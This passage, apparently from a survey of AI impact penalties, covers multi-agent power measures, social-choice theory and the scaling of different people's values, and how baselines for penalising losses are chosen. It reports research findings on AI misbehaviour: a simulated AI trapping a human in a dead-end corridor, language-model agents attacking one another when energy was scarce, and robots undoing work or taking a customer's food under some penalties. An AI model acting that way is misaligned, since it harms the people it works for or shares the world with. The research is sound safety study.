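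In their simulations, the human first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and train the AI against them, also for many random goals. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people do that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. The AI's POWER is again its attainable value averaged over its possible goals, because its policy is the best reply to the human's. The human's POWER measures how well the frozen policies work against the trained AI, so it is lower than what the human could attain.

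Harris and Suo calculated both figures for every pair of positions in a maze of 31 cells and then measured the correlation between them. A negative correlation means that the positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell:

| | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
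| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in all four cases, although the goals are independent. Stopping the agents from sharing a cell eases the conflict when they are short-sighted and worsens it when they are far-sighted. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand side by side, so they share an interest in keeping apart. A far-sighted AI can use the rule against the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside and the AI is close enough to block the way out. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the researchers raised γ above about 0.9. The constant-sum result doesn't explain the conflict, because the two agents' rewards don't have a fixed sum in the maze.

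The left-hand column is more surprising, because agents that can pass through each other cannot physically interfere. They still affect each other because the simulation gives every pair of positions its own random reward, so the human's reward depends on where the AI is as well as where the human is. Each time the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. The two agents' goals are statistically unrelated, but nearly all of them depend on the other agent's position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, agents that could share a cell would have no effect on each other. The right-hand column is better evidence about people, because people mostly care where a robot is only when it is in their way.

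The conflict lessens when the agents' goals partly agree. On a smaller 3-by-3 grid, the correlation between the two agents' POWER rose from about −0.5 to zero once the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2, and with identical goals the agents agreed on the value of every position. Harris and Suo also noticed that the human was easier to exploit if the AI had followed a fixed routine during the human's training instead of moving at random. They describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

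The later paper *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models mutual adjustment between agents, which Disempower-Grid leaves out. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state, and everyone else's actions as noise that weakens the signal. The method approximates the group's movements by linear equations over a short horizon, then finds a Nash equilibrium in how the agents spread their effort over possible actions. However, each agent acts to increase its own empowerment, and none has the job of protecting another.

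*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025) put language models in a simulated landscape where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another, without instructing them to survive. The models shared energy when it was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, the larger models attacked in 80% or more of cases, while the smaller ones did not turn aggressive.

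## Which of an agent's abilities deserve protection

Empowerment, the measure behind Disempower-Grid, counts every cell a person could choose to reach, whether or not they have any reason to go there. Outside a grid world, the designer has to decide which abilities matter. Suppose an AI is refitting the common room of a care home and can keep only one of three things: a piano that one resident, B, plays every day; a rack of thirty hand tools that nobody has touched for years; or a handrail on the way to the bathroom that nobody needs yet, but someone may soon.

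If the penalty covers the residents' present goals, the AI keeps the piano. If it covers every goal they might have, the AI keeps the tools, which make thirty jobs possible. If it covers a list of basic capabilities that includes moving around safely, the AI keeps the handrail.

### Present goals, possible goals and basic capabilities

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues protect people's expected returns on the goals they probably have. This comes closest to protecting welfare, if welfare means getting what one wants. But the AI has to find out what people want, and Heitzig and Potham doubt that it can, because goals change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. A resident who never touches the piano may dislike music, or may think the piano belongs to B. There is also a risk of manipulation, because if the penalty depends on what people want at the moment, the AI can remove the piano with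 little penalty by first persuading B to give up playing.

People also want things by mistake. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that won't work on it. Harsanyi would measure Ron's welfare by informed preferences, the ones Ron would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. This corrects for Ron's error but makes the AI's task harder because, as Harsanyi accepts, nobody can observe informed preferences directly.

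Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by protecting the ability to reach any goal a person might have. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. Someone who can choose any of k goals and be certain of reaching it has log₂ k bits of power, so eight such goals give 3 bits. The AI needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal they have. If B gives up the piano next year and takes up woodwork, the AI will already have been protecting B's ability to do woodwork.

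The drawback is that the AI protects options nobody wants at the expense of one that somebody needs. B loses the piano because the AI protects thirty tools that may never be used. The result also depends on whether the designer lists thirty goals or a single goal called "woodwork", and this choice distorts comparisons between people too. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI start by treating all goals alike and gradually give more weight to those that people seem to have. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant and the more it depends on guessing people's goals correctly.

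The idea of basic capabilities comes from the economist Amartya Sen. He argued that goods and income are only means, and that we should judge people's freedom by what they can do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. He called these functionings. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings within their reach. Sen's further reason for not relying on satisfied desires was that people who have long had very little may learn to want very little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and argued that everyone should have at least a threshold level of each. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

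A list of this kind suits an impact penalty in some ways. It covers the handrail before anyone needs it, gives no credit for the thirtieth tool, and would not include the ability to imprison one's neighbours. But many of the entries are hard to measure. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, cites the economist Wulf Gaertner's observation that life expectancy and literacy are fairly easy to measure, while self-respect and taking part in social life are not. Heitzig and Potham add that the AI would need a deep understanding of what the entries mean. If "play" is on the list, an AI with a shallow understanding could replace B's piano with a pack of cards because both are things people play with.

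### Counting options

Economists have studied a simpler form of the thirty-tools problem. They call the options open to a person an opportunity set and ask which of two sets offers more freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking. A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same.

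- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, so {x} ~ {y}.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms:

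$$A \succsim B \iff \#A \ge \#B$$

Here #A is the number of options in A, so the only ranking that satisfies the axioms is the one that counts options. To see why, take a town with a train, a red bus and a blue bus. By the first axiom, having only the train offers the same freedom as having only the blue bus. By independence, adding the red bus to both sets preserves the tie, so {train, red bus} ~ {blue bus, red bus}. The same step lets us swap any option for any other without changing the amount of freedom, so all sets of equal size tie. Monotonicity and independence together then rank every larger set above every smaller one.

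Most people would say that a train and a bus offer more choice than two buses of different colours. Pattanaik and Xu recognized this objection to counting options and traced it to the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same weakness. When a person can attain each of k goals for certain, the measure equals log₂ k, so it depends only on the number of goals. If the designer lists travelling by each bus as a separate goal, an AI could replace the train with a third bus in another colour without changing anyone's measured power.

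Klemisch-Ahlert examined two repairs. One gives each option a weight, so that an option that involves starvation adds less than one that doesn't. This means giving up the first axiom, and it doesn't deal with similarity, because the second bus has the same weight whether or not there is a first. Her other repair describes each option by numbers and measures the range that the set covers. Suppose trains leave at 8:00 and 9:00 and differ in nothing else. An 8:30 train adds no freedom by this measure, because it falls between the two, while a 10:00 train does. But four trains between 8:00 and 8:30 cover a narrower range than two trains at 8:00 and 9:00, even though they offer more options.

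Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only essential options, those whose removal would reduce the person's freedom. One test is whether a reasonable person might rank the option best in the set. A rusty chisel next to a good one would not qualify. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu find the essential options in the combined set and check which of the original sets contains more of them. If every option is always essential, this gives the same ranking as the counting rule.

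Their method resolves the complaint about useless options, but it can rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose nobody who had a car would take a bus, though some people would still prefer a bicycle or a boat. Three bus routes offer more freedom than a bicycle and a boat, by three essential options to two. A bicycle and a boat offer more than a car, by two to one. But a car offers more than the three bus routes, because none of the buses is essential when a car is available. An impact penalty needs a number for each situation, and no set of numbers can reproduce a circular ranking. Puppe and Xu conclude that ranking freedom takes more information than a list of essential options provides. Their ranking leaves out, for example, how similar the options are and how strongly people prefer them.

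### Excluding hostile goals

A different problem arises when one person's goals are about another person. Suppose A's possible goals include keeping B indoors, and B's include going out. No arrangement of the house can guarantee both. If the AI cuts B a spare key, it reduces A's ability to keep B in, so a penalty for reducing any of A's abilities would apply.

Harsanyi faced the same difficulty in utilitarian ethics, which requires us to promote everyone's satisfaction. He left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards A can't oblige anyone to help A hurt B. A remains a member of the moral community, and A's other wishes still count. In the paper that describes Ron, Harsanyi goes further and excludes all external preferences, those about other people's lives, from social welfare.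 Ng, an economist who comments on Harsanyi's work, likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious. Ignoring kind concern is less harsh than it sounds because, if a father wants his daughter to be fed, her own interest in eating already counts.

To apply the narrower exclusion, an AI would have to judge motives. A jealous ex-partner who locks B's door is hostile, but a nurse who locks it on a freezing night because B is confused is not. B is behind a locked door in both cases, so the state of the world is the same. Heitzig and Potham define goals by states so that the AI needn't interpret those goals.

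Neither version of the exclusion handles positional goals well. A goal is positional if achieving it depends on where a person stands relative to others, such as being first in a queue. A can want to be first without wishing B any harm, so excluding malice leaves the goal in, and A and B can't both achieve it. Excluding every goal that concerns other people removes it, since being ahead of B is partly a fact about B, but then the AI could send A to the back of the queue without penalty. The designer can sometimes restate a positional goal to avoid this problem, though not when someone wants to win a race. If A wants to be first only to catch a train, the goal becomes "be served by ten past nine", which a second counter might make possible for both A and B.

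### Rights over a private sphere

The designer could give each person some decisions that are theirs alone, such as what to read, instead of judging goals. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even very small rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A is a prude and B is not. Either A reads it, B reads it or nobody does.

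| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ranking | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| B's ranking | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

A would rather suffer the book himself than let B enjoy it, and B would enjoy A's discomfort even more than the book. Now apply the rights and the unanimous preference in turn:

1. If the choice is between A reading the book and nobody reading it, that is A's business. A prefers nobody to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "A reads it".
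2. If the choice is between B reading it and nobody reading it, that is B's business. B prefers to read it, so "B reads it" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer A reading it to B reading it, so "A reads it" ranks above "B reads it".

Sen's theorem is that no rule can meet two requirements for every possible combination of preferences. The rule must let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes, and it must follow any preference that everyone shares. For some combinations, whichever outcome the AI chooses, another ranks above it under these requirements.

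This matters for impact penalties because any rule that always gives credit for an increase in someone's value, such as a sum with positive weights, follows unanimous preferences. If those values measure how well people achieve their actual goals, and their goals include what their neighbours read, the rule must sometimes override somebody's right. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) found that the republican idea of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox. According to the blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who describe the same events in different ways.

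The designer can avoid this problem by ignoring A's wishes about B's reading and B's wishes about A's. The unanimous preference then disappears and B reads the book, but this applies Harsanyi's wider exclusion again. The designer can also treat a right as control over one's own actions instead of a say over outcomes. Each person may then pick up the book or leave it. A leaves it and B reads it, although both would have preferred that A read it and B did not. A penalty on lost abilities fits this view of rights fairly well, since the AI only has to keep the choices open and can let A and B bargain if they want to.

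In a queue, nobody can have a right to be first, because the front can't belong to both A's private sphere and B's. But each person can have a right to join on arrival and keep the place they take. The AI then mustn't move anyone back, but it doesn't have to give anyone the front place. Most people already run queues this way, though it favours those who can arrive early.

### Letting the total decide

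Heitzig and Potham do not exclude hostile goals or give anyone an absolute right, although they appeal to minimal individual rights to justify a strong aversion to inequality. They expect the measure itself to discourage the AI from helping one person harm another. If a tool would let A harm B, giving it to A raises A's power but lowers B's expected power, and B's loss should usually outweigh A's gain.

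They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, but an invented example shows how it could work. With their suggested settings, and ignoring delays, a person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared chances of attaining each goal. Suppose A and B can each attain eight goals for certain, which gives each of them 3 bits of power. The AI could give A a padlock for B's door, which would let A attain a ninth goal, keeping B in. If A is equally likely to have any of the nine goals, B has a one in nine chance of losing seven goals, all except staying at home. A's power would rise by 0.17 bits and B's would fall by 0.29, so the AI should not give A the padlock.

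But the margin is small. If A could also use the padlock to secure a bicycle, A would have ten goals and would lock B in one time in ten. A would then gain 0.32 bits of power and B would lose 0.26, so an AI that simply added up power would give A the padlock. Heitzig and Potham put extra weight on people with less power, which can reverse this result if the designer makes the weight large enough. The AI also calculates the danger from the goals A might have, without forming any belief about A's actual goals, so it would treat a kind neighbour and a vengeful one alike unless its model of their behaviour distinguished them in some other way. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they have not studied how people influence one another's power.

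The same formula gives an odd result for the queue. Suppose A and B are each certain to attain eight goals, and a coin toss will decide which of them attains a ninth, being first. Their powers add up to 6.09 bits. If the AI instead gives A the front place, the total rises to 6.17 bits, because the formula squares the chances and so counts one certainty for more than two even chances. The extra weight on the less powerful person does little to prevent this, since B can still attain the other eight goals. A designer who wants the AI to leave the coin toss alone would have to add a rule for that.

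## Putting different agents' abilities on one scale

Once designers have decided which abilities to protect, they still need to know how large a loss to agent B matches a given loss to agent A. Reward functions don't settle this. If a designer multiplies every reward in agent C's reward function by ten, the expected return of every policy open to C also grows tenfold, which changes every total that includes C's returns. But C's best policy stays the same, so C behaves as before, and nobody could tell by watching C which function is the right one.

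Economists have the same difficulty with utility, a number that represents a person's preferences. A person's choices between gambles determine how large one gap between outcomes is relative to another, but the unit is arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Nothing in their utility functions could make it true that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice as large as the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

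### Multiplying C's numbers by ten

Suppose the figures in the workshop table are expected returns, with a reward of 1 for finishing a job, and the designer changes C's reward to 10. The table compares the plans by the sum of the three values, by the lowest value (the worst-off rule) and by the product:

| | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
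| Plan 2 | 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| Plan 3 | 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.24 = 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| Plan 1, C × 10 | 0.90 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Plan 2, C × 10 | 0.50 + 0.50 + 4.00 = 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Plan 3, C × 10 | 0.80 + 0.45 + 2.40 = 3.65 | 0.45 | 0.864 |

Plan 2 now has the highest sum instead of plan 1, because C's gains count for ten times as much. The worst-off rule switches from plan 2 to plan 1, because C now appears to be the best off of the three under every plan, so the lowest value is always A's or B's. Plan 2 still has the highest product, since multiplying C's values by ten multiplies every plan's product by ten.

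However, the product depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to each of C's original values doesn't affect C's behaviour either, but it changes the products to 0.594, 0.350 and 0.446, so plan 1 comes first. The order of the sums stays the same, because each sum rises by 1.

In the formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the acting AI multiplies each agent's value by a caring coefficient before adding the results or taking the lowest. Setting C's coefficient to 10 therefore has the effect shown in the table. Setting every coefficient to 1 treats people equally only if their value functions share a unit.

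### Which comparisons each rule needs

In 1970 Sen proposed sorting aggregation rules by the comparisons between people that they require. Kevin Roberts and other economists worked out the main results over the next decade, and Roberts reviews them in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). If a designer can compare only units, it makes sense to say that A gains more than B loses, but not that A is better off than B. If the designer can compare only levels, the reverse holds.

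| What the designer can compare | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither units nor levels | A separate multiplier and added constant for each person | Only dictatorship by one person |
| Units only | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Weighted sums |
| Levels only | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | The value of one person, or of one position in the ranking, such as the worst off |
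| Both | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Sums, the worst-off rule and some others |

The second row leaves only sums because adding a separate constant for each person removes all information about who is better off, so the rule can use only gains and losses. The weights must be equal if the designer also wants to treat everyone alike. In the third row, equal treatment still leaves a choice of which position in the ranking to use, such as the median or the lowest. Also requiring that people with less count at least as much as people with more leads to the worst-off rule. The product isn't in the table because it needs a different kind of information: a meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit.

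The first row is closely related to economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Arrow's rules use only each person's ranking of the outcomes. He required a rule to produce a consistent ranking for any combination of individual rankings, to follow unanimous preferences, to compare two outcomes without regard to how people rank any others, and not to let one person always decide. No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three outcomes. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if the designer knows how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another but can't compare those strengths between people. When the rule compares only two plans, C's numbers contain only the gap between those plans, and the designer has no other gap to compare it with. The other rows of the table escape Arrow's result because they add comparisons between people.

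Even the last row restricts which rules a designer can use. Suppose a designer is indifferent between giving two people 10 each and giving them 8 and 14. Doubling every distance from 10 changes neither who is better off nor the relative sizes of the gaps, so the designer must also be indifferent between 10 each and 6 and 18. The rule therefore can't become stricter about inequality as inequality grows. According to Roberts, a rule that does so seems to need an independent yardstick that fixes what a given number means.

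Ranking gains and losses by size is also not enough, because A may gain more than B loses and more than C loses, but less than B and C lose together. Roberts proves that if the designer may use only such rankings, and only for the two plans being compared, the one kind of rule that meets Arrow's conditions adds up two people's values and ignores everyone else.

A rough exchange rate between people can be enough, though. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without knowing anyone's exact unit. In the workshop, let one unit of C's count as w units of A's or B's. The sums are then 1.50 + 0.10w for plan 1, 1.00 + 0.40w for plan 2 and 1.25 + 0.24w for plan 3. Plan 1 is highest when w is below about 1.67, and plan 2 is highest above that. A designer who is sure only that w lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore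 choose plan 1. If w might be 2, Sen would leave plans 1 and 2 unranked, while Roberts suggests estimating how likely each value of w is and comparing the expected sums.

The designer could also ask A, B and C what the exchange rate should be, but they may disagree. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) studies how to merge conflicting comparisons into one set. Under mild conditions, if people can compare only levels and differences, the merged set must copy one person's view.

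### Scaling by range or variance

The best-known fix gives each person's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. This rescaling cancels any multiplier or added constant, so C's factor of ten no longer matters. For the three workshop plans, the rescaled sums are 2.00, 1.33 and 1.22, so plan 1 ranks first.

This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes. A's values run from 0.50 to 0.90 and B's only from 0.45 to 0.60, but rescaling makes both ranges the same length. The method therefore favours people to whom the choice makes little difference.

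The result also depends on plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that gives A and B nothing and C 0.20. A's range now runs from 0 to 0.90 and B's from 0 to 0.60, which shrinks the rescaled differences between the original plans for both agents. The rescaled sum for plan 1 is still 2.00, but plan 2 rises to 2.39 and overtakes it. Range scaling avoids Arrow's theorem because it violates his condition that the comparison of two plans must not depend on other plans.

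Sen objected that range scaling is no fairer than other symmetrical methods, such as setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and making the values of all their outcomes add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge methods by whether they give everyone equal say, and tentatively conclude that equalising variance is best. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's values from their mean. Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives everyone the same variance.

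An invented example shows how range scaling differs from dividing by the standard deviation. Two workshop users, D and E, are considering ten possible layouts. D can do everything in five of them (a value of 1) and nothing in the other five (0). E's value is 0.5 in eight layouts, 1 in one and 0 in one. Both have a range of 1, so range scaling changes nothing, and a layout worth 1 to D and 0.5 to E beats one worth 0 to D and 1 to E by 1.5 to 1. If each user's values are instead divided by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for D and about 0.22 for E, the second layout wins by 4.47 to 4.24. Range scaling favours people like D, who find most outcomes either excellent or terrible, over people like E, who find most outcomes much the same and a few extreme.

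One argument for equalising variance is geometric. A person's values for n outcomes are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the points for people who are indifferent between all outcomes lie along a line. The further a person's point is from this line, the more influence they have on the sum. With the ordinary measure of distance, equal distance means equal variance, though another measure supports range scaling. The other argument, about voting power, is that when we are completely uncertain about everyone else's weight, a tiny increase in a person's own weight should bring the same expected benefit whoever that person is. Equalising variance is the only method that achieves this.

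Both arguments establish equal influence, but agents' needs can still differ. If D depends on the workshop for a living and E visits for fun, equalising their variances hides that difference. The result also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that any such method can produce circular choices if the designer rescales afresh for each decision. They prefer to rescale once, over all the decisions that might arise, which also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. But the designer must then estimate how likely every possible decision is, which they accept is much harder in practice.

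### Dividing by the baseline

A designer can also measure each person's change as a percentage of what they could attain if the AI did nothing. In the workshop, plan 1 changes the values of A, B and C by +12.5%, +20% and −50%, for a total of −17.5%. The totals for plans 2 and 3 are +62.5% and +10%, so plan 2 ranks first. If the designer compares only the largest percentage losses, plan 3 is best, because nobody loses more than 10%.

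This method cancels any multiplier on an agent's scale, but not an added constant, so like the product it needs a meaningful zero. It gives more weight to people who start with little, so a given loss counts four times as much for C as for A. Many people would welcome this extra weight, but it grows without limit as the starting value approaches zero, and the percentage is undefined for someone who starts with nothing.

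AUP's fraction is a weaker version, because it stays the same when every goal's rewards are multiplied by the same number but can change when only one goal's rewards are multiplied. In the earlier crate example, multiplying the second goal's rewards by ten raises the fraction from 0.3 to about 0.46.

### Probabilities and utility monsters

Heitzig and Potham start with the probability that a person will reach a goal, discounted for delay, rather than with a reward function. A probability has a fixed zero and a fixed maximum of 1, so it is the kind of yardstick Roberts describes. Heitzig and Potham point out that this also prevents domination by a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being that gets far more out of resources than anyone else.

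Suppose a monster gets a return of 1,000 from having the workshop to itself, while ten people would each get 1 from sharing it. If the designer adds up returns, giving the monster the workshop scores 1,000 and sharing it among the people scores only 10. If the designer instead adds up each agent's probability of reaching a single goal, the monster can contribute at most 1, so the ten people outweigh it by 10 to 1. Rescaling returns by their range or variance limits the monster in a similar way.

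The bound works whether the figure of 1,000 is a mistake, a lie or the truth. It assumes that reaching a goal is worth the same to everyone, so one person's goal of staying alive counts no more than another's goal of finishing a birdhouse. Using probabilities therefore favours people with modest goals over people with urgent ones.

The limit also applies to each goal rather than to each person, so the result still depends on how finely the designer divides people's goals, as it did with the thirty tools. Suppose the AI can keep either a lathe, which only A uses, or a kiln, which only B uses. Both people can reach two other goals either way. The designer lists four things A could make on the lathe but only one goal for B's pottery. A second list splits pottery into six goals, such as making a mug and making a vase. Each lathe or pottery goal is certain to be achieved with the right machine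 and impossible without it.

| What the designer adds up | Pottery as one goal: lathe / kiln | Pottery as six goals: lathe / kiln |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals within reach | 8 / 5 | 8 / 10 |
| Power in bits | 3.58 / 2.58 | 3.58 / 4.00 |
| Share of each person's list within reach | 1.67 / 1.33 | 1.25 / 1.33 |

By every measure, the AI should keep the lathe under the first list and the kiln under the second, although nothing in the workshop has changed. Taking logarithms to get bits makes each extra goal count for less but doesn't prevent the reversal. Using shares, as the original workshop table does, doesn't prevent it either, because losing the kiln removes a larger share of B's list when the list has more pottery goals. Giving A and B the same list wouldn't help with the first two measures, since that list could still describe pottery more finely than woodwork.

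Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power is unaffected by one kind of padding, which is adding goals that the person has no chance of reaching. But adding such goals would lower the person's share.

### Exaggeration

If the AI learns people's values from their own reports, people can choose their own scale. Under a sum, C can report ten times the true values, which moves the choice from plan 1 to plan 2 and raises C's true chance from 0.10 to 0.40. Under the worst-off rule, A can gain by reporting a tenth of the true values, which moves the choice from plan 2 to plan 1 and raises A's chance from 0.50 to 0.90. Under a product, multiplying all of one person's values by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, but A can move it from plan 2 to plan 3 by subtracting 0.4 from each of A's values.

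Rescaling the reports stops people from choosing their own unit, but they can still misstate how they value outcomes relative to one another. Range scaling, for example, gives people a reason to pretend that every outcome is either perfect or worthless. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that unless one person dictates the result, no rescaling method can both prevent people from gaining by lying and guarantee an outcome where helping anyone would require harming someone else.

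People can also mislead an AI that learns by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that acts for several people without knowing their reward functions. Each person first demonstrates what they want, and the AI then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The paper calls a procedure straightforward if each person has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. It uses Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to analyse the case where demonstrations matter little compared with what the AI does later. It concludes that a straightforward procedure without chance must then either limit the AI to two possible outcomes or let one person choose. If chance is allowed, the only other straightforward procedures are lotteries over procedures of much the same two kinds.

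A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows how easily a person can exploit a common learning method, in which the AI copies the average of the demonstrations. Suppose A wants the AI to spend 60% of its time on metalwork, and B demonstrates 30%. A can get this by demonstrating 2 × 60 − 30 = 90%, which brings the average to 60%. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the best misleading demonstration quickly even in larger problems, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent this kind of manipulation. It also cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples.

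The proposed remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. In what the paper calls a collegial mechanism, people earn a large part of their reward through their own work while the AI watches. Each person then maximises

$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\,R_i(\tau_{\text{AI}})$$

where τ_i is the person's own course of action, τ_AI is what the AI later does, and β is how much the person's own work matters to them. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and the AI takes a single action. A misleading demonstration costs at least β, and the most it can gain is M, so lying can't pay if β is greater than M. When rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between someone's best reward and their next best. This can be an enormous number if anyone is nearly indifferent between two options.

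Smaller values of β still reduce the incentive to lie. Consider a vote among three people on three options, which one voter values at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the others split between her second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. She does better by lying and voting for her second choice, which is worth 0.4. Now suppose β = 1 and she votes by acting on an option herself, so she gets the value of that option as well as the value of the result. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, more than the 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 she would get by lying. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. In their grid-world experiment, however, one person had reason to mislead the AI until β was about 100. At that value, a person's working day matters about a hundred times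 as much to them as anything the AI does later, so they may not need much help from the AI.

Knowing each person's favourite option also isn't enough to maximise a sum, even if people reveal their favourites honestly. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Both papers therefore propose that the AI should let people act in turn and reward each action only the first time a person chooses it. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose options from best to worst, which reveals their full ranking. The AI gives more points to options that people choose earlier and picks an option partly by chance. The best possible total is at most about √(M log M) times what the AI achieves on average, where M is now the number of options. This is a weak guarantee, and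 in the three-option example the AI would pick the middle option only about 30% of the time.

In analyzing this method, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues assume that each person's values for all the options add up to 1, much like the alternative Sen raised against range scaling. The method gives people a reason to reveal the order of their preferences, but the AI can't learn from it whether one person has far more at stake than another.

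## Baselines, and counting losses without gains

Even if A's, B's and C's values share a scale, a designer who wants to penalise losses must choose a baseline to measure them from. In the workshop, the obvious baseline is what each person could do if the AI did nothing. Plan 1 then takes 0.10 from C, plan 2 takes 0.30 from A and plan 3 takes 0.05 from B, so plan 3 does the least damage. Suppose the designer instead compares everyone with 0.50, an equal share of the total under inaction. Plan 1 leaves C 0.40 short, plan 2 leaves C 0.10 short, and plan 3 leaves B 0.05 short and C 0.26 short, a total of 0.31, so plan 2 now does the least damage.

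Both calculations use the same plans and scale. But comparing with inaction treats A as entitled to 0.80 and C to 0.20, while comparing with equal shares treats everyone as entitled to 0.50. A can then fall from 0.80 to 0.50 without penalty, and C's shortfall below 0.50 counts even though C never had more than 0.20.

The baseline matters even when only one person is involved. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm as a shortfall from a default level of utility. In one of their examples, a doctor can either prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) or operate. Surgery restores full health (utility 1) but carries a small risk of death (utility 0). Suppose that risk is 10%. If the default is full health, the drug does 0.5 of harm and surgery does 0.1 on average, so the doctor should operate. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has long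 been used to the drug, the drug does no harm and surgery does 0.05 on average, so the doctor should prescribe the drug.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the situation when the AI begins work. It gives the AI a reason to take food from someone who is about to eat it. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, both relative reachability and AUP with this baseline led a robot to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The same problem arises whenever people compete for something that gets used up. If A uses some timber, B and C can build less than they could at the start, so the AI has a reason to keep the timber from A, and likewise from B and C.

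A second possible baseline is inaction from the start, meaning the state the world would have reached by now if the AI had never acted. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead the AI to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the robot earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and under some versions of the penalty it then put the vase back on the belt. Suppose an AI's job is to transfer A's Friday booking to C, and it is rewarded at the handover. A's loss counts as long as C has the booking, so the AI has a reason to give it back to A.

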